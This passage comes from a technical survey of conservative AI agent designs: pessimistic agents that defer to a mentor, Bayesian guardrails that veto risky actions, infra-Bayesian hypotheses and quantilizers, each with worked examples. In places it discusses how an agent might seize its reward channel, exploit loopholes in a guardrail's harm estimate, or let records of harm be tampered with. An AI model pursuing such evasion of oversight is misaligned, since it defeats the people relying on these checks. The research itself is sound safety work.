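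The proof depends on the agent matching the mentor's value of 3/4 from every late step onward. If the agent plays tails and then never plays more heads than tails, its best option is to alternate the two. That sequence is worth less than 3/4 because it starts with tails and later rewards count for less. So whenever the agent plays tails, it must soon play enough heads to outnumber the tails. This proves only that the agent is somewhat biased toward heads, even though always playing heads would earn it 1 at every step.

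The example also exposes a weakness in the precedent theorem, which allows an agent to avoid causing an unprecedented event itself while making it easy for someone else to cause it. Suppose an outside observer is deciding whether the coin is fair or slightly biased toward heads. Cohen and Hutter show that under the agent's policy, the observer is certain to become 99 percent confident that it is biased. Reaching that confidence is an unprecedented event, and for a high enough β the precedent theorem implies that the agent is unlikely to trigger it. Both results can hold only if the mentor usually makes the decisive flip, after the agent's own choices have brought the observer close to 99 percent.

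Cohen and Hutter have only informal reasons to expect the agent to beat its mentor in more realistic settings. An agent that is 99 percent pessimistic should act on any regularity that its evidence makes more than 99 percent certain, and they think people very often fail to notice such regularities.

The paper makes another informal argument about an agent that could seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one model, the agent earns reward by satisfying the operator, and in another, it earns reward whenever someone presses the right keys. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its robustness set would not, because the takeover earns little under the first. In his summary, Cohen suggests that this protection needs a much lower β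 than a strong guarantee against human extinction would. The paper does not claim to have settled the matter.

The full agent is intractable, so Cohen imagines approximating it with an adversary. The adversary takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world model that fits past observations but in which the plan goes badly. Cohen is unsure whether such approximations would preserve the safety results.

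### A guardrail that bounds the probability of harm

A guardrail can also use the robustness set to check another agent's decisions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that examines each action an AI system is about to take and rejects it if the risk of harm is too high. The paper illustrates the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee adopts its members' highest estimate of the probability of harm, the true probability cannot exceed it.

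Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for choosing which alarming theory to act on. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm that theory assigns to the proposed action, then uses the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues first consider independent observations drawn from one fixed source. As data accumulate, the true theory's weight approaches one, and from some point on it outweighs every other theory. After that, the chosen theory never understates the true probability of harm, because a rival with a lower weight can match or beat the true theory's product only if it assigns a higher probability of harm. The result does not specify how much data the guardrail needs.

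An acting agent changes what it observes, so its data are not independent draws from a fixed source. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the same martingale argument as Cohen and Hutter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The true probability of harm is then at most the largest product of any theory's posterior weight and the harm probability it assigns, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. This bound is weak, and it is useless when the division pushes it above 1.

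A better bound comes from ranking the theories by weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set at all times. It follows that

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

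The threshold α works in the opposite direction from β, since a lower α keeps more world models and makes the guardrail more cautious. Of the four world models in the earlier table, an α of 0.05 keeps the first three. Model 3 qualifies because 0.07/0.97 is about 0.07, while model 4, at 0.03, does not. Suppose that model 3 gives the new plan a 60 percent chance of causing harm, the others give it 1 percent, and the guardrail rejects anything above 10 percent. The probability-weighted average over all four models is about 5 percent, so a guardrail that used it would allow the plan. The cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate among the models it keeps, 60 percent, and rejects the plan. At an α of 0.1, it would drop model 3 and allow the plan.

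If the four models started with equal weights of 0.25, an α of 0.05 would require δ to be above 0.2, so the guarantee would hold with a probability of just under 80 percent. At that δ, the weak bound for the new plan is about 84 percent, and the better bound is 60 percent.

The guardrail has its own version of the undetectable catastrophe. One theory may describe when harm occurs, and another may describe when someone records it. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. With a low enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both. If it does, and the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first action that would corrupt them.

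### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the 10 arms has a known list of ten features, each either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The agent starts out considering all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely, and it tends to pick the arms it expects to give the highest rewards. If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, so the agent risks causing an explosion by pursuing high rewards.

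The researchers tested four guardrails: two of their own, one that used the average probability of harm across all theories, and one that was given the true theory. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each guardrail. An episode ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

When α was close to one, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the bandit often exploded. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At middle values, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as conservative as the one with a low α, even though the data violated its assumptions. α therefore controls caution, but the experiment does not show that the cautious guardrail balances safety and reward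 better than averaging does.

A second test measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theory guaranteed. The guarantee is weak here because each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, which makes it meaningless unless α is below about 0.001. The good overall rate was also misleading, because the overestimates came mostly from safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of one half, a guardrail with a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, which is a serious failure.

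### Planning and vetoing

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the guardrail both use the worst plausible world model, but for different purposes. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case. It needs no separate definition of harm, because every catastrophe it considers takes the form of lost reward. The guardrail can supervise an agent with any goals and any design instead of choosing a plan itself, but it needs a way to predict harm. Bengio and colleagues assume this will come from data that carry information about harm.

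That independence creates a danger the planner does not face. The supervised agent may be searching for actions with high reward, and the guardrail will underestimate the risk of some of them. Bengio and colleagues ask, as one of their open problems, how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

A guardrail that checks one action at a time can also let risk accumulate. Even the cheating guardrail, which used the true probabilities, allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a risk of up to 10 percent. If every action carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93 percent. The planner evaluates whole policies, so its worst case includes the risks of later steps.

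Rejecting an action also requires deciding what to do instead. The pessimistic agent has a mentor who chooses for it, while the guardrail in the experiment ends the episode. Ending the episode is harmless in a bandit problem, but stopping halfway through a medical procedure or a bridge repair could cause harm.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI research program aims to build a powerful system that predicts the world without trying to change it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* supplies part of the program's mathematical background. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm. The other AI could be a powerful general agent, another Scientist AI, or a narrow system such as a self-driving car. If the predictor gives an unprecedented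 situation a probability of effectively zero, the probability of harm in that situation is undefined, so the paper proposes being conservative in such cases.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest formal treatment. It proposes training a "Predictor" to estimate the probability that statements in ordinary language are true, given a fixed body of data. The data distinguish facts from claims. If a company calls its product safe, that counts as evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor must judge separately whether the product is safe. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, which is meant to avoid giving it any reason to steer events.

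Separate software, which people can inspect, controls how the predictions are used. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, it queries the Predictor for how much the step would raise the odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer and can switch to a safe fallback.

The theorem in the 2026 paper addresses a different fear from the one in 2024. Bengio and colleagues now ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, one that underestimates harm so consistently that its guardrail lets a disaster through. They group Predictors by how well they do on the training objective and prove that

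probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favors one Predictor over another, and C_bad limits how much training can increase that share. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each group were dangerous, and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality is simple algebra, so the case for safety depends on the arguments that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that a disaster would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to occur by chance, and that training provides no signal that would favor them.

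Even if those arguments succeed, the theorem does not protect against an honest mistake. It measures safety relative to the beliefs that an ideal Bayesian would form from the same data, and Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the data are sufficient to recognize the relevant hazards. The 2026 guardrail compares a single estimate of harm with its threshold, with some margin for approximation error, whereas the 2024 guardrail used the highest estimate among the plausible theories. In the four-model example, a single estimate would put the risk of the new plan at about 5 percent and hide the model that puts it at 60 percent.

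Others have proposed additions that could make up for some of this. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of a wider system that would also include independent verification and operational controls. If an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and other, partly independent checks would supplement its assessment. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) would replace the single estimate of harm with a credal set, a set of probabilities with no weights assigned to them. The guardrail would judge an action by the highest probability of harm in the set, and could allow the action, abstain or defer.

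## Hedging without a complete hypothesis about the world

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem applies only if one of the agent's world models is true in every detail. Two other proposals from alignment research have weaker requirements. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, a hypothesis can describe a few regularities and leave the rest of the world unspecified. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer stays close to the behavior of a trusted source, and its safety guarantee holds no matter how wrong its world model is.

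An agent has little hope of forming a complete hypothesis, because the world contains the agent's own hardware and other agents at least as complex as itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's theory, uses "irreflexivity" for an agent's inability to specify a hypothesis computationally more complex than itself. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a related problem in games. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it, so if both play such strategies, each may face a strategy they had ruled out.

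Lanzani's coin agent at least settled on a belief, but an agent whose hypotheses omit the truth may never settle on one. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed chance of heads and initially considers every value equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the prediction keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome it has just seen, but the next, longer run consists entirely of the other outcome.

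### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set containing every probability distribution that fits the regularities the hypothesis specifies. The agent chooses its plan by maxmin, which means it picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. The set is convex, so it includes every mixture of its members. Including mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because a mixture's expected utility lies between those of its components.

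Suppose an agent can bet on each toss of a coin, winning or losing 1, or skip the toss and get 0. It has a hypothesis that even-numbered tosses come up heads 90 percent of the time, whatever happened before. The hypothesis doesn't cover the odd-numbered tosses, which might always be heads, always be tails, or depend on someone who can predict the agent's bets.

| Toss | Chance of heads under the hypothesis | Worst case for heads | Worst case for tails | Choice |
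|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Anything from 0 to 1 | −1 | −1 | Stay out |
| Even | 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 | Bet heads |

If the hypothesis is true, the agent earns an average of 0.4 a toss, and nothing that happens on the odd-numbered tosses can reduce this. A Bayesian agent could also learn the pattern in the even-numbered tosses, but it would have to assign a probability to heads on the odd-numbered ones, and it would bet on them unless that probability was exactly one half. Against someone who could predict its bets, it would lose 1 on every odd-numbered toss, and its average would fall to −0.1.

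*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) defines a general class of problems in which only some elements of a sequence are predictable. In one example, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month and can learn how the drugs affect two symptoms, but a third symptom varies in ways that nobody understands well. The doctor looks for the treatment that does best if the third symptom varies in the worst possible way.

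An infra-Bayesian agent can give each of many hypotheses a prior weight and then average their worst-case values. Lanzani's agent does much the same with its structured models, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst plausible hypothesis.

Critics often object that such an agent would be paralyzed, since almost any action could end badly in some conceivable world. Supporters reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. For example, one hypothesis might set a low limit on the chance that a bridge will collapse in the next minute. Once the agent has learned that this hypothesis fits, it can cross the bridge. The reply works only if the agent has such a hypothesis. If its hypotheses allow the worst possible outcome after every action, all actions have the same value and the agent has no basis for choosing.

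### An opponent who can predict the agent

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the advantage of credal sets with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and other players, chooses which question to ask. The other player can answer or decline. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1.

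Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. He therefore values the bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents, and accepts. But he has only a one-in-four chance of being right on both questions. Otherwise, Omega can ask a question that he will get wrong, so Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also gives each answer even odds but makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Whatever answers she plans to give, her credal set includes a distribution in which Omega chooses against her, so she declines.

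Bob's mistake is arguably his model of Omega, since a Bayesian who considered an adversarial Omega likely enough would also decline. Supporters of infra-Bayesianism answer that irreflexivity prevents an agent from accurately modeling an opponent more powerful than itself, and that Ingrid doesn't need such a model.

A commenter on the introduction questioned whether irreflexivity makes learning impossible. In the commenter's example, an unknown rule labels each network of points with the size of either its largest group of mutually connected points or its largest group with no connections between them. Both sizes are very hard to compute in general, but a learner can identify the rule by asking for the label of a fully connected network of n points, which is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied that the example was valid but such cases were contrived, arguing that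 nobody could, in practice, specify a set of hypotheses that was both feasible to learn and included an exact description of the universe.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set after an observation is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. This can make an agent abandon a good plan even when nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow and bets on red or black for a prize of 1. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is worth exactly 2/3, because the agent wins with any of the 60 black or yellow balls. Planning to bet on red is worth only 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

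The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each distribution separately, the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of red from 1/3 to 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches. This update ignores the good chance the agent had of winning on yellow in the urns with few black balls.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping, for each distribution, two things that Bayes' rule discards: the probability of the observation, without rescaling it to 1, and the expected utility from the outcomes that did not happen. With b black balls, a bet on black is then worth b/90 from the present bet plus (60 − b)/90 from yellow, which is 2/3 for every b. A bet on red is worth 30/90 plus (60 − b)/90, which is only 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent still bets on black as planned.

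If the credal set contains only one distribution, the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary Bayesian would, because the extra information multiplies the value of every action by the same number and adds the same constant. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Kosoy, connects this approach to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. The drawback is that the agent's updated beliefs depend on its utility function and on what it would have done in situations that never arose.

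### What the regret bounds promise

Kosoy tests how well such an agent can learn by measuring its regret, the gap between the reward it earns and a benchmark. In her version of the bandit problem, the agent chooses an arm in each round, and an adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. After T rounds,

regret = T · max over x of min over p in h(x) of E_p r(x, y) − expected total reward,

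where h(x) is the credal set that the true hypothesis gives for arm x, y is the outcome and r is the reward. The benchmark is what an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

For a class of linear problems, Kosoy proves that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the hypotheses. If the constant were 10 and there were no logarithmic factors, regret would average at most 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

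Her algorithm considers the hypotheses still consistent with the evidence, picks the one that guarantees the highest reward, and repeatedly plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis. If rewards fall short of the guarantee, that is evidence against the hypothesis. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about anything that hypothesis leaves open.

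The benchmark can be low. In the coin example, it is 0.4 a toss when each pair of tosses is treated as one round. If the odd-numbered tosses all happened to be heads, betting on heads every time would earn 0.9 a toss, but the bound would still guarantee only about 0.4. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, defend this choice of benchmark by citing an earlier result that, in some problems, regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the time horizon.

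More than one hypothesis can be true, since a vague hypothesis and a precise one may both allow what actually happens. Appel and Kosoy observe that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis will earn at least about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the odd-numbered tosses come up heads 80 percent of the time, and the agent has a second hypothesis that specifies both this and the pattern in the even-numbered tosses. The agent's average earnings should then approach 0.7 a toss.

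The method extends the theory to a much wider range of problems and uses a simulated betting market to forecast the results of each action. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. This prevents any bettor from profiting forever, which limits how long the forecasts can conflict with a true hypothesis.

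The market also includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecasts overestimate rewards. For example, a true hypothesis may guarantee that an action earns at least 0.7. If the action earns 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but doesn't conflict with the hypothesis, so only the pessimistic bettor would correct it.

### What must still be true

The bounds rest on a weaker assumption than realizability. At least one hypothesis must contain the true environment, meaning that the actual distribution of outcomes always lies within that hypothesis's credal set. The hypothesis that anything can happen always meets this condition, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. A more specific hypothesis can guarantee a higher reward but is more likely to be false.

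In the coin example, if heads came up on 85 percent of even-numbered tosses, the agent's hypothesis of 90 percent would be false. Adding a hypothesis for every possible percentage would fix this, but not if the percentage drifted over time. The agent could allow for drift with the hypothesis that the chance of heads on those tosses is at least 80 percent. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover such hypotheses, because it applies only to regularities that are equations about average outcomes. She reports that simple problems whose hypotheses set only a minimum or maximum expected reward often have poor regret bounds. Some critics also suspect that even hypotheses that leave much of the real world unspecified would need an unmanageable amount of detail to be useful.

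For safety, the larger gap is irreversible harm. Suppose one bad action would reduce all later rewards to zero. Any true hypothesis in these bandit problems would have to allow zero reward after every action, because its credal sets cannot change with the agent's history. The benchmark would then be zero, and an agent could take the bad action in the first round and incur no regret. Appel and Kosoy also cover problems with several steps, but the agent restarts from the same state in each episode. Cohen and Hutter's agent, which hands control to a mentor when it cannot rule out disaster, addresses this danger more directly.

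Another obstacle is that Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for multi-step problems is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case of the linear bandit problem in which the possible arms and outcomes each form a ball. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so most computer scientists would not expect any efficient algorithm to solve them. Kosoy and Pathak regard their result as a small step toward alignment.

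### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer gets its safety guarantee from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans a competent person might propose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system whose task is to make money on the stock market. If the system only maximizes expected profit, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

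A quantilizer chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions in the trusted distribution by the utility that its world model predicts.
2. It keeps the best fraction q, measured by the probability that the trusted distribution gives them.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

(Here q is a fraction, whereas in earlier formulas it was a model.) When q is 1, the agent just imitates the trusted source. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer limited to actions the trusted source might take.

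Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a combined trusted probability of q, so dividing by q makes their new probabilities sum to 1. Every other action gets zero. It follows that Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. For any cost function c that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

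Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds for any ranking of actions, including one based on a wrong world model, and the designer does not need to know the cost function.

Suppose one in a million of the trusted plans would crash the market, and the agent's world model predicts the highest profits from those plans. A maximizer would certainly choose one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would keep the best hundredth of the plans, and its chance of choosing one that causes a crash would be one in ten thousand, which is the highest risk the bound allows.

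The next table shows what the agent gains in return if the predicted utilities of the trusted plans follow a normal distribution.

| Fraction q | Average predicted gain, in standard deviations | Maximum risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each row multiplies the permitted risk by ten but adds less to the predicted gain than the row before. An agent that made any action more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution would violate the bound if that action were the only costly one. A quantilizer maximizes predicted utility within this limit by giving the best actions as much probability as possible.

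### Why the bound weakens over many steps

The bound applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of n steps, it can be up to (1/q)^n times as likely as the trusted source to take a particular sequence of actions. Suppose three actions together cause a disaster, and the trusted source takes each with probability 0.01. The source then has a one-in-a-million chance of taking all three. But if each action is the highest-ranked at its step, an agent with q = 0.01 is certain to take all three.

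The agent could instead quantilize once over complete plans, which would keep the factor at 1/q however long the plans were. It would then need a trusted distribution over complete plans and would have less room to improve on the trusted source. Choosing from the best hundredth of a set provides about 6.6 bits of selection, roughly as much as choosing the better option in seven yes-or-no decisions. This could be valuable for a short task but might make little difference to a plan with a thousand steps. Some critics conclude that a quantilizer is just a weak optimizer. Its defenders can answer that some tasks need only a modest improvement on what people already do.

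Another objection is that ranking plans by predicted utility favors plans whose value the world model overestimates. The quantilizer does not prevent this, but it limits how much more likely a bad plan can become than under the trusted distribution. If that distribution already includes dangerous plans, the quantilizer can still choose them, and can make them more likely up to the same limit.

The requirement that costs are never negative is restrictive, because trusted people often prevent harm in ways that nobody asked for or measured. Suppose half of the trusted plans prevent an accident, at a cost of −1, and the other half cause one, at a cost of 1, so the average cost is zero. If the world model ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always causes an accident, even though the bound on its expected cost is twice the trusted average, which is zero. The designer can restore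 the bound by measuring cost from the best outcome, so that the good plans cost 0 and the harmful ones cost 2. The trusted average is then 1 and the bound is 2, which allows the quantilizer to cause an accident every time.

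## Robust control and conservative agents compared on one decision

The examples so far differ from rule to rule, which makes the rules hard to compare, so suppose every agent faces the same choice. A familiar action has given a reward of 0.6 every time the agent has taken it. Nobody has tried the novel action, and the agent has two models of what that action would do.

| World model | Weight | Familiar action | Novel action |
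|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.97 | 0.6 for certain | 1 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0 |
| Rival | 0.03 | 0.6 for certain | 0 for certain |

Both models predict every past payoff perfectly. Zero is the worst possible result, and for Cohen and Hutter's agent it would mean no reward ever again.

An expected-utility agent values the novel action at 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.96, and takes it. It would refuse only if the rival's weight rose above 39 percent. Taking the action is the correct choice if the weights and payoffs are right. A designer who wants the agent to refuse must doubt the rival's weight of 3 percent, or believe that a payoff of 0 understates how bad failure would be.

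### Where each rule refuses

A multiplier agent that uses the main model as its reference values the novel action at −(1/λ) ln(0.99e^(−λ) + 0.01). This value falls below 0.6 once λ exceeds about 7.6. At that point the agent acts as if the probability of failure were about 95 percent instead of 1 percent. Under this worst-case model, the novel action's average reward is only about 0.05, and the penalty adds the other 0.55.

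The rival is not among this agent's models, but the worst case it hedges against is almost as extreme. At the threshold, that worst case is about 4.2 nats from the main model, while certain failure is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, away. The effect of adding the rival as a second structured model depends on how the agent combines the two. If it judges each action by the worst structured model, it refuses at every λ, however little weight the rival has. If it averages over the models, as Lanzani proposes, the threshold only falls from about 7.6 to 7.3.

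When β is below 0.97, the robustness set of Cohen and Hutter's agent contains only the main model, and the novel action has a pessimistic value of 0.99. When β is 0.97 or more, the set also includes the rival model. The novel action's worst case then drops to 0 while the familiar action's stays at 0.6, so the agent refuses the novel action.

Suppose the harm guardrail counts a payoff of 0 as harm and limits risk to 10 percent. Averaging over the two models gives a risk of about 4 percent, so the novel action would be allowed. If α is 0.03 or less, the cautious guardrail from Bengio and colleagues includes the rival model, uses its risk estimate of 100 percent, and rejects the action. For the guardrail's estimate to be reliable 95 percent of the time even if the rival is true, α would have to be below 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.0015.

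The other guardrail, designed for independent data, has no α. The rival model's weight times its harm probability is 0.03, compared with 0.0097 for the main model, so this guardrail also rejects the action. But its guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires any two models to make different predictions about the data, and these two make the same predictions about everything the agent has seen.

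### What moves the refusal point

The agents can all refuse, but they refuse for different reasons. Changing one number at a time shows what each refusal depends on.

| Change to the decision | Multiplier agent refuses when | Pessimistic agent refuses when | Cautious guardrail rejects when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | λ > 7.6 | β ≥ 0.97 | α ≤ 0.03 |
| Rival's weight is 0.003 | λ > 7.6 | β ≥ 0.997 | α ≤ 0.003 |
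| Main model's chance of failure is 0.001 | λ > 11.5 | β ≥ 0.97 | α ≤ 0.03 |
| Main model rules out failure | Never | β ≥ 0.97 | α ≤ 0.03 |
| Familiar action also has a 1 percent chance of paying 0 | Never | β ≥ 0.97 | α ≤ 0.03 |

The multiplier agent's refusal depends on the main model assigning a 1 percent chance to failure. If the main model assigned that failure zero probability, the worst-case model would too, at every λ. The multiplier agent therefore has no protection against a failure that an overconfident main model wrongly treats as impossible.

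In the last row, both actions carry the same 1 percent risk of yielding 0. The hedge inflates both risks, but the novel action keeps its advantage because it yields more when it succeeds, so the agent takes it at every λ. It does this even though it has seen the familiar action's risk many times and has only a theory about the novel one. With a single reference model, the multiplier rule has no input for how much evidence supports a probability.

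The pessimistic agent and the guardrail have the opposite weakness, since both depend on the rival model being on the list. Without it, the main model would hold all the weight, so the pessimistic agent would take the novel action at every β and the guardrail would allow it at every α. A multiplier agent with λ = 8 would still refuse. Cohen and Hutter's much longer list of models would include such a rival, but it would be less tractable.

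### Fear that follows fit

With λ fixed at 8, the multiplier agent refuses the novel action no matter how many familiar payoffs it has seen. Lanzani argues that the worse an agent's models fit past data, the more it should fear misspecification. This would help the agent that keeps betting on a coin its models describe wrongly, because it would stop as its errors mounted.

In this decision it has the opposite effect. Each payoff of 0.6 from the familiar action is exactly what the models predicted, so the agent's concern falls to zero. The agent then averages over the two models like any Bayesian, values the novel action at 0.96, and takes it. The models' good record comes entirely from the familiar action, but the lower λ applies to the novel action as well. Lanzani also considers giving each model its own level of concern, based on that model's record. This would not help, because the main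 model and the rival have the same perfect record.

Lanzani describes the same pattern in monetary policy. A central bank chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one, and its model omits the fact that the aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy the model fits well, so the bank becomes less concerned that its model is wrong and switches to the aggressive policy. The model then fits badly, so the bank becomes more concerned and returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani proves that if the bank's concern responds strongly enough to poor fit, it never settles on either policy. He considers this consistent with historical cycles in monetary policy.

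If the agent in the example can survive a payoff of 0, as a central bank can survive a spell of volatile inflation, it is reasonable to let its fear of model error depend on how well its model fits the data. One failure would raise the rival model's weight from 3 percent to about 76 percent, and the agent would return to the familiar action after losing 0.6. But if the failure is permanent, the agent's concern rises too late to help.

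Lanzani's safety guarantee does not cover this case. It requires that the same single model fit best whichever action the agent takes, and that models which agree about one action also agree about the others. He notes that this rules out bandit problems such as this one, where the two models tie on the familiar action and disagree about the novel one. In an extension to agents that plan ahead, he reports that sufficiently patient agents learn to act well in bandit problems when their models are correct. But patience gives an agent a reason to try the novel action for information, which is what a conservative agent is designed to avoid.

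### Fear that follows novelty

After a million payoffs from the familiar action, Cohen and Hutter's agent still weights the two models at 0.97 and 0.03. With β at 0.97, it therefore refuses the novel action on the millionth round for the same reason as on the first. Only trying the novel action could give evidence for one model over the other, and the agent leaves that to its mentor.

Whether the agent's mentor tries the novel action depends on what the agent expects the mentor to do. The agent's own best plan has a pessimistic value of 0.6. If the agent is sure that the mentor would choose the novel action, it compares that choice with its own plan using a sampled world model. It draws the main model 97 percent of the time, and under that model the mentor's choice is worth 0.99, a gain of 0.39. The agent asks if the gain exceeds a random margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, so overall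 it asks about 19 percent of the time. If the mentor then succeeds, the agent discards the rival model, which gave success zero probability, and adopts the novel action. If the agent is instead sure that the mentor would choose the familiar action, it expects no gain from asking, and the novel action stays untried.

The full agent may stay cautious even after the novel action succeeds once. Its list of models is long enough to include one in which the first use of the action is harmless and the second is fatal, and the first success is not evidence against that model.

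Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar caution from an agent that simply maximizes expected reward. Instead of taking the worst case over a set of models, they change the scale of the rewards the agent believes possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a huge loss, −L, that never actually occurs. In the example, the rival would predict −L rather than 0 for the novel action, whose expected value becomes

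0.97 × 0.99 − 0.03L.

The agent refuses when this is below 0.6, which happens once L exceeds about 12. There is no cutoff, so a less probable rival can still cause a refusal if L is large enough. With the rival's weight at 0.003, L would have to exceed about 129.

Good experience makes this agent more wary of novel actions. Suppose L is 100 and the agent starts with no experience. Suppose it also considers a third model, again with a weight of 0.03, in which the familiar action is the disastrous one. It then values the familiar action at about −2.4 and the novel action at about −2.0. Ebtekar and Cohen have the agent hand control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or lower, so the mentor acts. If the mentor takes the familiar action and receives 0.6, the agent rules out the third model. It now values the familiar action at 0.6 and the novel action at about −2.1, so it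 keeps taking the familiar action. The same payoffs lead Lanzani's agent to try something new, but this agent avoids doing so because it now has more to lose.

An agent that fears novelty needs a way to decide what counts as novel, because every moment is unprecedented under some description. Even a familiar payoff may be the 734,912th, which has never happened before. Ebtekar and Cohen measure a moment's novelty by the length of the shortest program that could read the agent's history as it unfolds and stop at exactly that moment. A program that stops when the agent first takes the novel action is shorter than one that stops at the 734,912th payoff, which has to contain that number or something equally specific. The agent's prior gives less weight to models that need longer programs, so it gives much less weight to a disaster scheduled for an arbitrary ordinary round than to one triggered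 by the first novel act.

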